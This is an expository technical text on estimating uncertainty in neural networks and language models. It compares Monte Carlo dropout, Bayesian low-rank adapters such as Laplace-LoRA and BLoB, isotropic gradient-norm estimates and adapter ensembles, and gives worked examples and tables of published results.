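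Most people who adapt a language model download a pretrained one and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that deep ensembles are therefore often limited to moderate-sized models trained from scratch, and that copies fine-tuned from the same model tend to stay in the same valley of the loss landscape.

Researchers have trained independent language models at smaller scales. *Pre-training under infinite compute* uses 300-million-parameter models, each trained on 200 million tokens. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) describes ensembles of up to 20 models with 12 layers each, trained for 40 passes over 20 million tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided much of the training by using published models, since some developers of open research models release several versions trained from different seeds.

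Substitutes that need less compute share some training or parameters between members, which usually makes the members more alike. *Snapshot ensembles* save several copies from one training run, and these typically stay in one valley of the loss surface. *BatchEnsemble* gives each member a small adjustment to a shared set of parameters, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that its members make nearly identical predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one language model part of the way, then continued training several copies of it, each on the remaining data in a different order. Copies that separated later disagreed less.

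## Leaving dropout on at prediction time: Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets many slightly different networks from a single training run. It switches off random parts of the trained network, records the prediction, and repeats this with other parts switched off. It treats the variation between predictions as uncertainty about the model. This takes much less computation than a deep ensemble because there is only one network to train and store. But the amount of variation depends on the dropout rate, which someone has to choose, and the method assumes the network was trained with dropout, which developers of large language models have mostly stopped using.

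### Dropout during training

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, the *dropout rate*, choosing anew at random for every training example. Researchers introduced it in 2012 to reduce *overfitting*, in which a network fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) write in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that dropout makes units less dependent on one another.

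A *mask* is a particular choice of which units are on and off. Most software scales up the surviving outputs to keep the average the same. Suppose the final output is the sum of two units that contribute 3 and −1, for a total of 2. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the software doubles whatever survives, so the four equally likely masks give 4, 6, −2 and 0, which also average 2.

After training, people normally switch dropout off, and the network then gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

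### Many masks, one network

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Run the same input through it many times, with a new random mask each time.
3. Average the outputs to get the prediction.
4. Use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty about the model.

For numerical predictions, Monte Carlo dropout adds a constant to the variance across dropout masks to allow for noise in the data. For predictions over a set of answers, one can treat each mask as an ensemble member and calculate the mutual information as before.

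In the example above, the standard deviation across the masks is about 3.2. If the two units had contributed 1 each, the output would still be 2, but the masks would give 4, 2, 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The spread therefore reflects how heavily the output depends on individual units.

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii. Far beyond the dates in the training data, an ordinary network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout left on, the same network's prediction was still absurd, but it had wide error bars.

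### The Bayesian argument

*Variational inference* is a common way to approximate the posterior over a network's parameters. It searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In the family Gal and Ghahramani use, each weight matrix is a fixed matrix with randomly chosen columns set to zero. A column holds the weights that carry one unit's output to the next layer, so zeroing it has the same effect as dropping that unit.

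If q is a distribution in this family and W stands for the weights, the quantity to minimise is the divergence from q to the posterior. By Bayes' rule, it equals

KL(q‖posterior) = −E[log p(data | W)] + KL(q‖prior) + log p(data)

where E is an average over weights drawn from q. The last term is the same for every q, so only the first two matter. The first is the network's average loss over random masks, which ordinary dropout training estimates by drawing one mask per example. The second works out approximately as a penalty on the squares of the weights, which most training already includes under the name *weight decay*. Anyone who trains a network with dropout and a suitable amount of weight decay is therefore already doing this minimisation. The posterior in question belongs to a *deep Gaussian process*, a layered statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

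The closest distribution in a family can still be a poor match. With a dropout rate of 0.5, every weight that dropout affects is zero half the time, regardless of the data. These distributions also put all their probability on a few exact values, while the usual prior is spread smoothly, so the divergence between them is infinite. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, describes two repairs for the infinite divergence, neither of which makes the family more flexible: replacing each exact value with a very narrow bell curve, or using a prior that covers only the numbers a computer can represent.

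### A spread that ignores the amount of data

In a 2016 workshop paper on the "dangers of dropout", Ian Osband objected that the spread of the predictions does not shrink as data accumulate. For example, if a network has a single weight of 2, an input of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5, its rescaled output is either 0 or 4. The standard deviation is therefore 2, whether the weight was learned from ten examples or ten million.

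Compare this with a Bayesian who starts with no opinion about the weight. If each example measures it with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, her uncertainty after n examples is 1/√n:

| Examples | Spread from dropout at a rate of 0.5 | Bayesian standard deviation | Dropout rate that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.00025 |
| 10 million | 2 | 0.00032 | 0.000000025 |

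Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) gave a short proof of the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, and copying every example many times leaves that average unchanged. The trained weights and their spread under dropout therefore stay the same, although a Bayesian who received that many separate observations would become much more certain. They call the result "somewhat contrived", but it shows that a fixed dropout rate does not account for how much evidence there is.

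Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected some of Osband's calculations and worked out the spread for a simple network that adds up K equal weights. If the dropout rate is r and the training targets average ȳ, the variance after training is

K r(1 − r) ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)²

This formula includes the size of the target but not the number of examples or the noise in them, so a network that predicts 20 will have twice the standard deviation of one that predicts 10, even if the evidence for both is equally good. Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with networks of 500 weights. At a dropout rate of 0.5, making the data ten times noisier raised the variance only from 0.21 to 0.25, while lowering the rate to 0.2 cut it to between 0.06 and 0.08.

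They also trained a larger network on noisy data with a constant average. Its last layer included a bias, a number added to the output that dropout does not affect. Training drove all the weights to zero and the bias to the average, so the predictions made with dropout on had no spread.

Language models show the same dependence on the dropout rate. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) estimates the mutual information for each token from 100 dropout masks at a rate of 0.1, and finds that the estimate rises with the rate. A user can therefore raise or lower the apparent uncertainty by changing the dropout rate, as with temperature.

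In a network with several layers, more data can still make some outputs less sensitive to the dropout masks by changing the weights. But Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) acknowledge in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed dropout rate is a defect. With a fixed rate, training can reduce the spread only by shrinking the weights, and it cannot shrink them all to zero and still fit the data.

### Learning the rate from data

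Gal and colleagues address this by learning the dropout rate during training. The divergence from the prior then includes a term that favours rates near 0.5. As the dataset grows, this term matters less and fitting the examples matters more, which pushes the rate towards zero. Ordinary training cannot adjust the rate of an on-off switch in small steps, so they replace each switch with a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to either end.

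They tested this on points scattered around a straight line, with noise whose standard deviation was 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the layer. The estimated uncertainty about the model also fell, and the estimate of the noise approached the true value. *Deep Insights* proves that, for linear regression, the best dropout rate goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit.

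This answers the objection that the rate can never adapt to data, but it doesn't guarantee a good approximation. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer point out that nothing is known about how fast the approximation improves or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference. *Deep Insights* reports mixed results from choosing the rate this way. Under one assumption about the noise, a rate of 0.5 gave a better value of the training objective than no dropout, but the network without dropout predicted new data better.

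Dropout can also produce a distribution with the right width but the wrong shape. To match the width of the Bayesian's distribution after ten million examples, the one-weight network needs a dropout rate of 0.000000025. It would then output almost exactly 2 nearly every time, and 0 about once in 40 million masks. The Bayesian's uncertainty is a narrow bell curve around 2, but a hundred masks would almost certainly all give the same output.

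### A test with a gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout's uncertainty estimates increase where there is no training data. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, with none in the middle, between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared dropout at a fixed rate of 0.15 with a Gaussian process and with a small Bayesian neural network, which they sampled from an approximation to its full posterior.

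Both Bayesian methods had narrow 95% intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the training range. The dropout intervals stayed about the same width everywhere. In a second test, on a surface with a hole in the training data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole while its reported variance stayed flat.

Repeating the training with other random seeds gave different curves but the same flat intervals. When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions from several seeds, the uncertainty grew in the gap, much as it did for the Bayesian methods, because the networks' predictions differed most where they had no data. Omitting dropout, which makes the combination a deep ensemble, brought the results even closer to those of the Bayesian methods.

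These were small regression problems, and the networks had 32 units per hidden layer for the curve and 124 for the surface. Gal and Ghahramani's networks, whose error bars did widen far from the data, had 1,024. *Deep Insights* advises using large networks for this reason, so the flat intervals may partly reflect the small size. Djupskås and colleagues also did not test learned dropout rates, and they say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method entirely. Their results are still a good reason not to assume that dropout's intervals will widen where there is a gap in the training data.

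### Masks for tokens and masks for answers

Language models already pick tokens at random, so dropout adds a second source of variation. How long the program keeps each dropout mask determines what the variation in the answers measures.

If the program keeps one dropout mask for a whole answer, each mask acts as an ensemble member. If the model favours Oliver Cromwell as the commander at Naseby under half the masks and Thomas Fairfax under the other half, every answer names one man or the other. The program can also draw several answers under the same mask, which shows how much of the variation comes from the masks and how much from token sampling. Asking the same masked model two related questions gives a joint prediction of both answers.

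If the program instead draws a new mask at every token and reprocesses the text so far, one answer can combine several members, so "Oliver Fairfax" becomes possible, as it did with step-by-step averaging. All the answers then come from one averaged distribution, so comparing them cannot reveal how much the members disagree. The program can measure that disagreement by applying many masks to the same text and comparing the next-token probabilities directly, as in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*.

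Always taking the most probable token is another way to isolate the effect of changing the network. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, using random noise instead of dropout and keeping the same noise throughout each answer. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B's answers varied more when the majority answer was wrong. The entropy of these answers correlated at 0.58 with the entropy from ordinary token sampling, so the two kinds of variation overlap but are not interchangeable.

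### Models that never trained with dropout

Older language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used dropout at a rate of 0.1. Liu, Bauer and Manning report that large language models no longer use it in pretraining. The developers of the open Llama models do not mention it, and developers of the leading closed models seldom publish such details. Pretraining now usually goes through the text only once, so models have little chance to overfit. When Liu, Bauer and Manning pretrained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters at several dropout rates, the ones without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and reading. Developers still use dropout in fine-tuning, which often repeats the same examples.

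The Bayesian argument does not apply to a model trained without dropout. Training fitted only the complete network to the data, so there is no reason to treat the masked versions as plausible alternatives to it, and they may simply be damaged. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues switched off 1% of the outputs in some of the upper layers of a language model, and its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. When they instead added a small random amount to the outputs, accuracy was 70.8%. They suggest that dropout does more harm because it removes information completely.

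Liu, Pourreza and colleagues recommend adding noise to find errors. In tests on six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, combining noise with token sampling ranked wrong answers above right ones more reliably than token sampling alone on all three sets of questions. The average gain was 0.046 on mathematics but only 0.011 on trivia, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They describe this as capturing epistemic uncertainty. A more cautious reading is that wrong answers tend to be easier to disturb. Liu and colleagues chose the amount of noise by trying several levels on questions with known answers. Nothing ties that amount to how much the model learned about a subject, so Osband's objection applies here too.

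Dropout at prediction time can also seriously reduce accuracy in older designs. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 small models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, to judge whether answers and story endings were right. With dropout on at a rate of 0.1, ten of the models became less accurate. The largest drop was from 73.5% to 49.7%, about the level of guessing. However, they scored each mask separately, while Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions across masks before scoring, so some of the smaller losses might disappear in normal use. They also conclude that reasoning withstands dropout better than memory, but average accuracy on their reasoning questions was close to 50% even without dropout, which left little room for it to fall.

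Where dropout helps, a simpler method may help more. In *UAT-LITE* (2026), averaging predictions over ten dropout masks made BERT's probabilities better calibrated, but adjusting the temperature on questions with known answers worked considerably better. However, adjusting the temperature cannot measure disagreement between models.

Monte Carlo dropout also requires choosing which layers to apply dropout to. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses dropout to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model uncertain on purpose, and trains probes to recognise the resulting activations. On graduate-level science questions, probes that read the activations before the model answered scored 0.59 at detecting real errors when dropout was in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They scored 0.45, worse than guessing, when it was in the layers that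 process each token separately.

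## Putting a probability distribution over a low-rank adapter

A posterior over parameters would show how tightly the training data constrains each weight, which a fixed dropout rate does not. But a large language model has far too many weights to calculate this posterior. When people fine-tune a large model, they often train only a small add-on and leave the rest of the network unchanged, and a posterior over the add-on is much easier to approximate. Using it can make the fine-tuned model far better calibrated, but this approach treats everything the model learned in pretraining as certain.

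### A small addition to a large matrix

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large matrices, which its layers use to transform their inputs. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, keeps each original matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

The attention layers of Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, use matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so each matrix has 16,777,216 entries. Suppose A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Each has 32,768 entries, so the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many as the original matrix. A condenses the layer's 4,096 inputs into 8 numbers, and B turns those 8 numbers into 4,096 adjustments to the output. The adapter's *rank* is 8.

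The saving matters even more for a posterior. Fully describing a bell curve over n weights requires a variance for each weight and a covariance for each pair, which fill an n-by-n table. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that this table would be 7 billion by 7 billion for all of Llama 2 7B. Adapters of rank 8 cut the number of weights to about 6 million. The table would still have 36 trillion entries, or 144 terabytes at four bytes each, but a compressed version is practical.

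### Measuring the spread after fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues call their method Laplace-LoRA. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the adapter in the usual way.
2. Estimate how sharply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights.
3. Invert this curvature to get the spread of a bell curve centred on those weights.
4. Treat the model's output as a straight-line function of the adapter weights near their trained values.
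5. Draw many sets of output scores from the resulting distribution, turn each set into probabilities, and average them.

The second and third steps make up the *Laplace approximation*. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data leave little doubt about that weight. For a single weight, the variance is

1 / (F + λ)

Here F is the curvature due to the data, and the prior is a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1/λ. If F is 96 and λ is 4, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Ten times as many similar examples would raise F to 960 and cut the standard deviation to about 0.03. The spread narrows as evidence accumulates, which answers Osband's objection to dropout. If the weight has no effect on how well the model fits the examples, F is zero and the standard deviation stays at the prior's 0.5.

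With many weights, F is a matrix. Yang and colleagues compress it by approximating the part for each adapter matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For the matrix A above, this reduces about a billion entries to about 17 million, and they compress the larger factor further. The approximation keeps correlations between weights in the same matrix and ignores those between different matrices. When they also dropped the correlations within each matrix, the method no longer gave consistent improvements. They choose λ by how well the whole approximate posterior accounts for the training data, so they don't need to set aside examples for tuning.

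The fourth step uses the uncertainty about the weights to calculate uncertainty about the answer. A model's scores before softmax are called *logits*. A yes-or-no question needs only one, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). Suppose the logit is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Suppose also that the logit changes by 20 for each unit change in our single weight. A variance of 0.01 in the weight then becomes a variance of 20² × 0.01 = 4 in the logit.

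The last step averages the probability over this distribution. A standard approximation for a logit with mean μ and variance v is to divide the mean by

√(1 + πv/8)

and then convert to a probability as before. Here the divisor is 1.60, so the logit shrinks from 2 to 1.25 and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.78. The exact average is also 0.78 to two decimals. It falls because the two directions have unequal effects: a logit of 4 would raise the probability only to 0.98, but a logit of 0 would lower it to 0.50.

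Laplace-LoRA corrects each question's prediction separately, whereas temperature divides every logit by the same number. If another question also has a logit of 2, but that logit changes by only 2 per unit of the weight, the logit's variance is 0.04 and the probability stays at 0.88. The draws can also serve as ensemble members. In the first example, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.77 bits, of which 0.25 bits come from disagreement between draws.

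For questions with several options, Yang and colleagues found that formulas like this one did considerably worse than drawing random logits and averaging, perhaps because the formulas leave out how the logits vary together. For a yes-or-no question, averaging can never move the probability across one half, because the bell curve is symmetrical, so Laplace-LoRA can make a model less confident in a wrong "yes" but cannot change the answer to "no".

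### What Laplace-LoRA gained on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. One was the small version of Winogrande, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two names or nouns. It has 640 training examples, so the model had seen each one about 30 times by the time they compared methods, and it had become badly overconfident.

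The calibration error below is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, across groups of answers with similar confidence. The loss is the usual logarithmic penalty.

| Method on small Winogrande | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4% | 31.2 | 3.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67.8% | 29.4 | 2.81 |
| Three separately trained adapters | 68.0% | 24.7 | 2.46 |
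| Laplace-LoRA, output layer only | 67.4% | 22.8 | 0.98 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all adapters | 67.3% | 2.1 | 0.60 |

These are large gains, but the starting point was very poor. Assigning both options a probability of 50% every time would produce a loss of 0.69, far better than the fine-tuned model's 3.15. Assigning each of the model's answers a probability of 67%, its actual accuracy, would produce a loss of 0.63. Laplace-LoRA's 0.60 is only slightly better, so most of its gain came from removing overconfidence in general, and little from distinguishing more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

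Adjusting the temperature also removes general overconfidence. Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to choose the temperature. The adjusted model had a calibration error of 12.8 points on small Winogrande, against 7.8 for Laplace-LoRA. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the adjusted model had the lower error, 4.6 points against 7.5.

To test the model on unfamiliar questions, they trained it on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other subjects. Laplace-LoRA cut the calibration error from 34 to 16 points on computer science, from 34 to 18 on health and from 35 to 25 on law. It beat every other method in that comparison, which did not include temperature scaling. But the model answered only 37% of the law questions correctly, and with a calibration error of 25 points, its confidence was still a poor guide to whether it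 was right.

### Learning the spread, or adding it without training

*BLoB* (2024), short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, learns the spread during fine-tuning instead of measuring it afterwards. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, describe the procedure and compare it with its rivals. Each entry of A has a mean and a standard deviation, while B remains an ordinary matrix. At each training step, the program draws a random A from these distributions and adjusts the means, the standard deviations and B to reduce

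loss with the drawn weights + β × KL(distribution over A‖prior)

Random changes to the weights usually make predictions worse, so the first term favours a small spread. The second favours a spread close to the prior's, which has a variance of 1. For a single weight whose loss has a constant curvature of F, the best compromise is a variance of

β / (F + β)

When β is 1, this is the same as the Laplace formula with λ = 1, but the methods differ on real networks, where the curvature is not constant. BLoB also ignores correlations between the entries of A, and noise during training affects the means it learns. With F at 96, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the variance from about 0.01 to 0.001.

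ScalaBL (2025) also learns the spread during training, but it limits the randomness to a short list of numbers placed between B and A. At rank 8, ScalaBL adds 8 spread parameters per matrix, compared with 32,768 for BLoB.

Training-free Bayesianization (TFB), also from 2025, adds random noise to the weights of a trained adapter. It adds less noise in directions that B amplifies, so that the resulting noise in the full matrix is about the same size in each direction. A single number sets the overall amount of noise, and TFB searches for the largest amount that keeps the loss on a chosen set of examples within a tolerance, which Samplawski and colleagues set at 0.3%.

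TFB is convenient for anyone who already has a trained adapter, but its spread measures how much noise the adapter tolerates rather than how much evidence supports the weights. The search depends on the average loss and not on the number of examples, so Osband's objection to dropout also applies to TFB.

### How the methods compare in 2026

Samplawski and colleagues tested all of these methods on Qwen3, a family of open models, using text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and text-and-image models with 2 to 8 billion. They argue that earlier studies relied too much on questions the models could already answer. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When fine-tuning teaches a model so little, a posterior over the adapter becomes a compute-intensive way to adjust confidence.

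Winogrande leaves the model more to learn, and its training sets come in several sizes. The first three numeric columns below show the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error after training on different numbers of Winogrande examples. The last column shows its calibration error on physics questions after training on OpenBookQA.

| Method | 160 examples | 2,558 examples | 10,234 examples | Unfamiliar physics |
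|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.4 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning with adjusted temperature | 13.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 16.9 |
| Ten separately trained adapters | 25.2 | 11.9 | 5.2 | 28.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 17.7 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 12.1 |
| BLoB | 12.6 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| ScalaBL | 15.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 21.9 |
| TFB | 23.1 | 14.0 | 4.1 | 23.8 |

The differences between methods shrink as the training set grows, as expected if the methods measure uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. With 160 examples, BLoB had the lowest calibration error, but its average loss was 0.72, slightly worse than giving both options 50%. Adjusting the temperature gave a loss of 0.64. However, this comparison favors temperature adjustment, because Samplawski and colleagues could use more than 30,000 other labelled questions to choose the temperature. Someone with only 160 labelled examples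 in total would have to divide them between training and tuning.

Temperature also did better than BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB on the unfamiliar physics questions, although Ovadia and colleagues had found that it failed under large changes in the data. In another test, Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images. The ordinary fine-tuned model still had low entropy on images it got wrong, while the Bayesian methods had much higher entropy. Temperature was again competitive.

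The strongest evidence for the Bayesian methods came from active learning. The task was to match a graph to its equation, and training began with ten labelled examples and added ten each round. The Bayesian methods chose examples by mutual information and the others by total entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower loss than the non-Bayesian methods, and ScalaBL's was the lowest. Part of this gain may come from better-calibrated predictions rather than a better choice of examples, because both lower the loss.

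Samplawski and colleagues conclude that BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL are the most promising methods, and that they often do better than separately trained adapters with less training. Samplawski also led the work on ScalaBL, so a ranking from another group would be useful. Samplawski and colleagues rate Laplace-LoRA lower because its results were inconsistent and it needed far more memory than the others during prediction, especially with larger models. Yang and colleagues reported only 1% to 5% more memory, but they measured it during fine-tuning and the curvature calculation. The methods that draw random weights run the whole network once per draw, so ten draws take about ten times the computation of an ordinary prediction.

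Samplawski and colleagues recommend that anyone who only wants a well-calibrated classifier collect a validation set and adjust the temperature. They think Bayesian adapters are most useful when the base model contains little information about the subject and there are few training examples.

### What the frozen base model leaves out

All these methods average over adapters while keeping the same base weights. In symbols, the prediction for an answer y to a question x is

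p(y | x) = average of p(y | x, W₀, adapter) over the posterior for the adapter

The posterior over adapters depends on the fine-tuning data, while the pretrained weights W₀ stay fixed. The posterior therefore accounts for other adapters that would fit that data, but not for other base models that pretraining might have produced.

Suppose half of all possible pretraining runs would give a logit of 4 in favour of dating the Battle of Naseby to 1643, the other half would give a logit of 4 in favour of 1645, and uncertainty about the adapter would add a variance of 1 to each. By the law of total variance, the logit's overall variance is 1 + 16 = 17, where the 16 comes from differences between pretraining runs. Someone who downloads one of the mistaken base models and fits a Bayesian adapter to it can measure only the adapter's variance of 1. Accounting for that variance lowers the probability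 of 1643 from 0.98 to 0.97, while averaging over all the pretraining runs would lower it to 0.5.

A Bayesian adapter can still increase uncertainty on questions far from the fine-tuning data. Examples about pronouns may leave some adapter weights almost unconstrained, and if the answer about Naseby is sensitive to those weights, its logit will have a large variance. But that variance reflects the answer's sensitivity to the adapter, not the quality of the historical evidence in the pretraining text. The adapter would reduce confidence in a true answer just as much if it had the same logit and sensitivity.

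Yang and colleagues applied Bayesian methods to fine-tuning partly because large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated, while fine-tuned ones often are not. This is a good reason to correct fine-tuning first, but a well-calibrated model can still have a confident misconception about a particular question.

### Approximations that cover every weight

To include what pretraining taught, a method has to assign some uncertainty to the base weights. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, do this with a very strong simplification. Like Laplace-LoRA, they treat the output as a straight-line function of the weights. If g is the *gradient*, the list of how fast the answer's probability changes with each weight, then the variance of that probability is approximately

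gᵀ Σ g

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances for all the weights. They then assume that Σ is *isotropic*: every weight has the same variance, and no two weights are correlated. The estimate reduces to the sum of the squared entries of g, multiplied by an unknown constant. For a network with two weights and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), it is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. It requires one run forwards through the network and one backwards, with no extra training, and was 46 to 107 times faster than methods based on sampling.

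Grünefeld and colleagues argue that assuming equal variances is better than estimating curvature from substitute data, even though training must have determined some weights more precisely than others. Measuring the true curvature requires the pretraining data, which developers seldom release, and substitute data distort the result. The researchers showed this with a small model that sorts posts from online discussion groups. Curvature estimated from posts on one topic made the uncertainty too low on that topic. The equal-variance estimate's ranking of posts had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking based on all the training data, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the single-topic estimates.

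They also argue that the assumption becomes more accurate in large networks, where the loss is nearly flat in most directions and the prior determines most of the spread. They compared the estimate with much more exact calculations of the posterior on small artificial problems, where rank correlations in classification ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. In tests across network sizes, the match was good for the smallest networks, worse for medium ones, and better again for those with about a million parameters. A rougher reference method extended the comparison to about 100 million parameters, but the language models they later studied have billions.

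The estimate is especially weak on confident errors. For a yes-or-no question with a probability of p, the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. If two answers have equally sensitive logits but probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the estimate for the first is about 640 times smaller. A misconception held with near certainty can therefore have almost no measured uncertainty, even though the method covers every weight. Like a fixed dropout rate, the estimate also does not account for the amount of training data.

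On real questions, the results were modest. Grünefeld and colleagues scored several measures at detecting wrong answers from four language models (guessing scores 0.5):

| Measure | TriviaQA (factual recall) | TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| p(1 − p), from the model's own probabilities | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
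| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The isotropic estimate added a little to the model's own probabilities on popular misconceptions, but on factual recall it was close to guessing and its contribution was not statistically significant. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that factual errors can occur without disagreement among plausible parameters. They also say results varied too much between models for the method to be reliable on individual answers. The estimates cannot be used to compare uncertainty between models, because the constant is unknown for each model.

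*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, by Grünefeld and colleagues, applied the isotropic estimate at every token of written-out reasoning in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using school mathematics and logic problems. The estimate for the next token tended to be higher when a model was reasoning towards a wrong answer than towards a right one. But the estimate for the final answer was lower when that answer was wrong, so a user who read it as a measure of ignorance would trust wrong answers more than right ones.

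They suggest that the wrong answers were closer to what the models had seen in training. This is possible, but they did not compare the answers with the training data. High confidence does not fully explain the result either, because p(1 − p) for the final answer was generally higher when the answer was wrong.

They then trained classifiers to predict whether each answer was right, based on how several kinds of uncertainty changed during the reasoning. The best score was 0.81 on the mathematics problems, and for one model the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. Classifiers that used only the isotropic estimate did slightly worse than those that used only entropy or p(1 − p), which take less computation.

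Even an exact measurement of curvature over every weight would describe only the region around one trained network. Fort and colleagues found that image networks from separate training runs disagreed far more than networks sampled around one solution. If language models behave similarly, a different pretraining run could have learned the right date for Naseby even if no setting of the weights near the present model's produces it.

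## Comparing fine-tuned copies and models from different developers

Almost no one who wants a second opinion on an answer can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large language model. Two cheaper ways to build an ensemble are to fine-tune one pretrained model several times or to query models that different companies have already trained. Fine-tuned copies of one model inherit the same errors from pretraining, so disagreement between them cannot reveal those errors. Models from different developers share fewer errors, but still many more than they would if their errors were independent.

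### Making several copies of one model

Every fine-tuned copy starts from the same pretrained weights, so the copies can differ only in what happens afterwards. Someone building an ensemble can vary:

- the random starting values of any parameters that fine-tuning adds
- the order of the training examples
- the subset of examples that each copy sees
- training settings, such as the size of each step

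With low-rank adapters, all the copies begin with identical predictions. Developers usually start an adapter's matrix A at random values and B at zero, so their product is zero. The first training step changes only B, because changing A has no effect while B is zero. The change in B depends on A, which differs between copies, so their predictions begin to diverge.

*LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) gives storage sizes and loading times for LLaMA 13B, an open model from that year. The full model takes up 25 gigabytes and each adapter 30 megabytes, so five full copies would need 125 gigabytes, while one base model with five adapters needs just over 25. Loading an adapter takes 0.1 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for a full model. Adapters mostly save memory, because five adapters still take five training runs and every question must go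 through the whole network once per adapter.

### How much the copies help

Wang and colleagues trained five adapters on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions, for 20 passes through the training data. Averaging the five adapters' predictions usually improved accuracy and calibration over a single adapter. Monte Carlo dropout on one adapter gave only a marginal improvement. Fine-tuning several copies of the last layer alone took fewer computing resources, but the model learned too little. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was 52%, compared with 83% with adapters.

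The ensembles did much worse when there were few training questions:

| Question set | Training questions | Ensemble's accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 6 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,119 | 69% | 19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 411 | 41% | 40 | 4.04 |

A model that gave all four options on the STEM exams equal probability would have a loss of 1.39, far lower than the ensemble's 4.04. If one of the five copies is sure of the right answer, the averaged prediction gives that answer a probability of at least one fifth, for a loss of at most 1.61. Since the ensemble's loss was much higher, all five copies must have given the right answer almost no probability on many questions. Wang and colleagues prevented the worst losses with a very strong penalty on the size of B, and got the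 lowest losses by combining this penalty with an ensemble.

They also tested what makes the copies differ. Changing only the adapter's starting values or only the order of the data was enough to make an ensemble useful, and the order contributed more. But the benefit could vanish when they stopped training early or strongly penalised predictions that differed from the pretrained model's, because copies that stay close to their common starting point make similar predictions.

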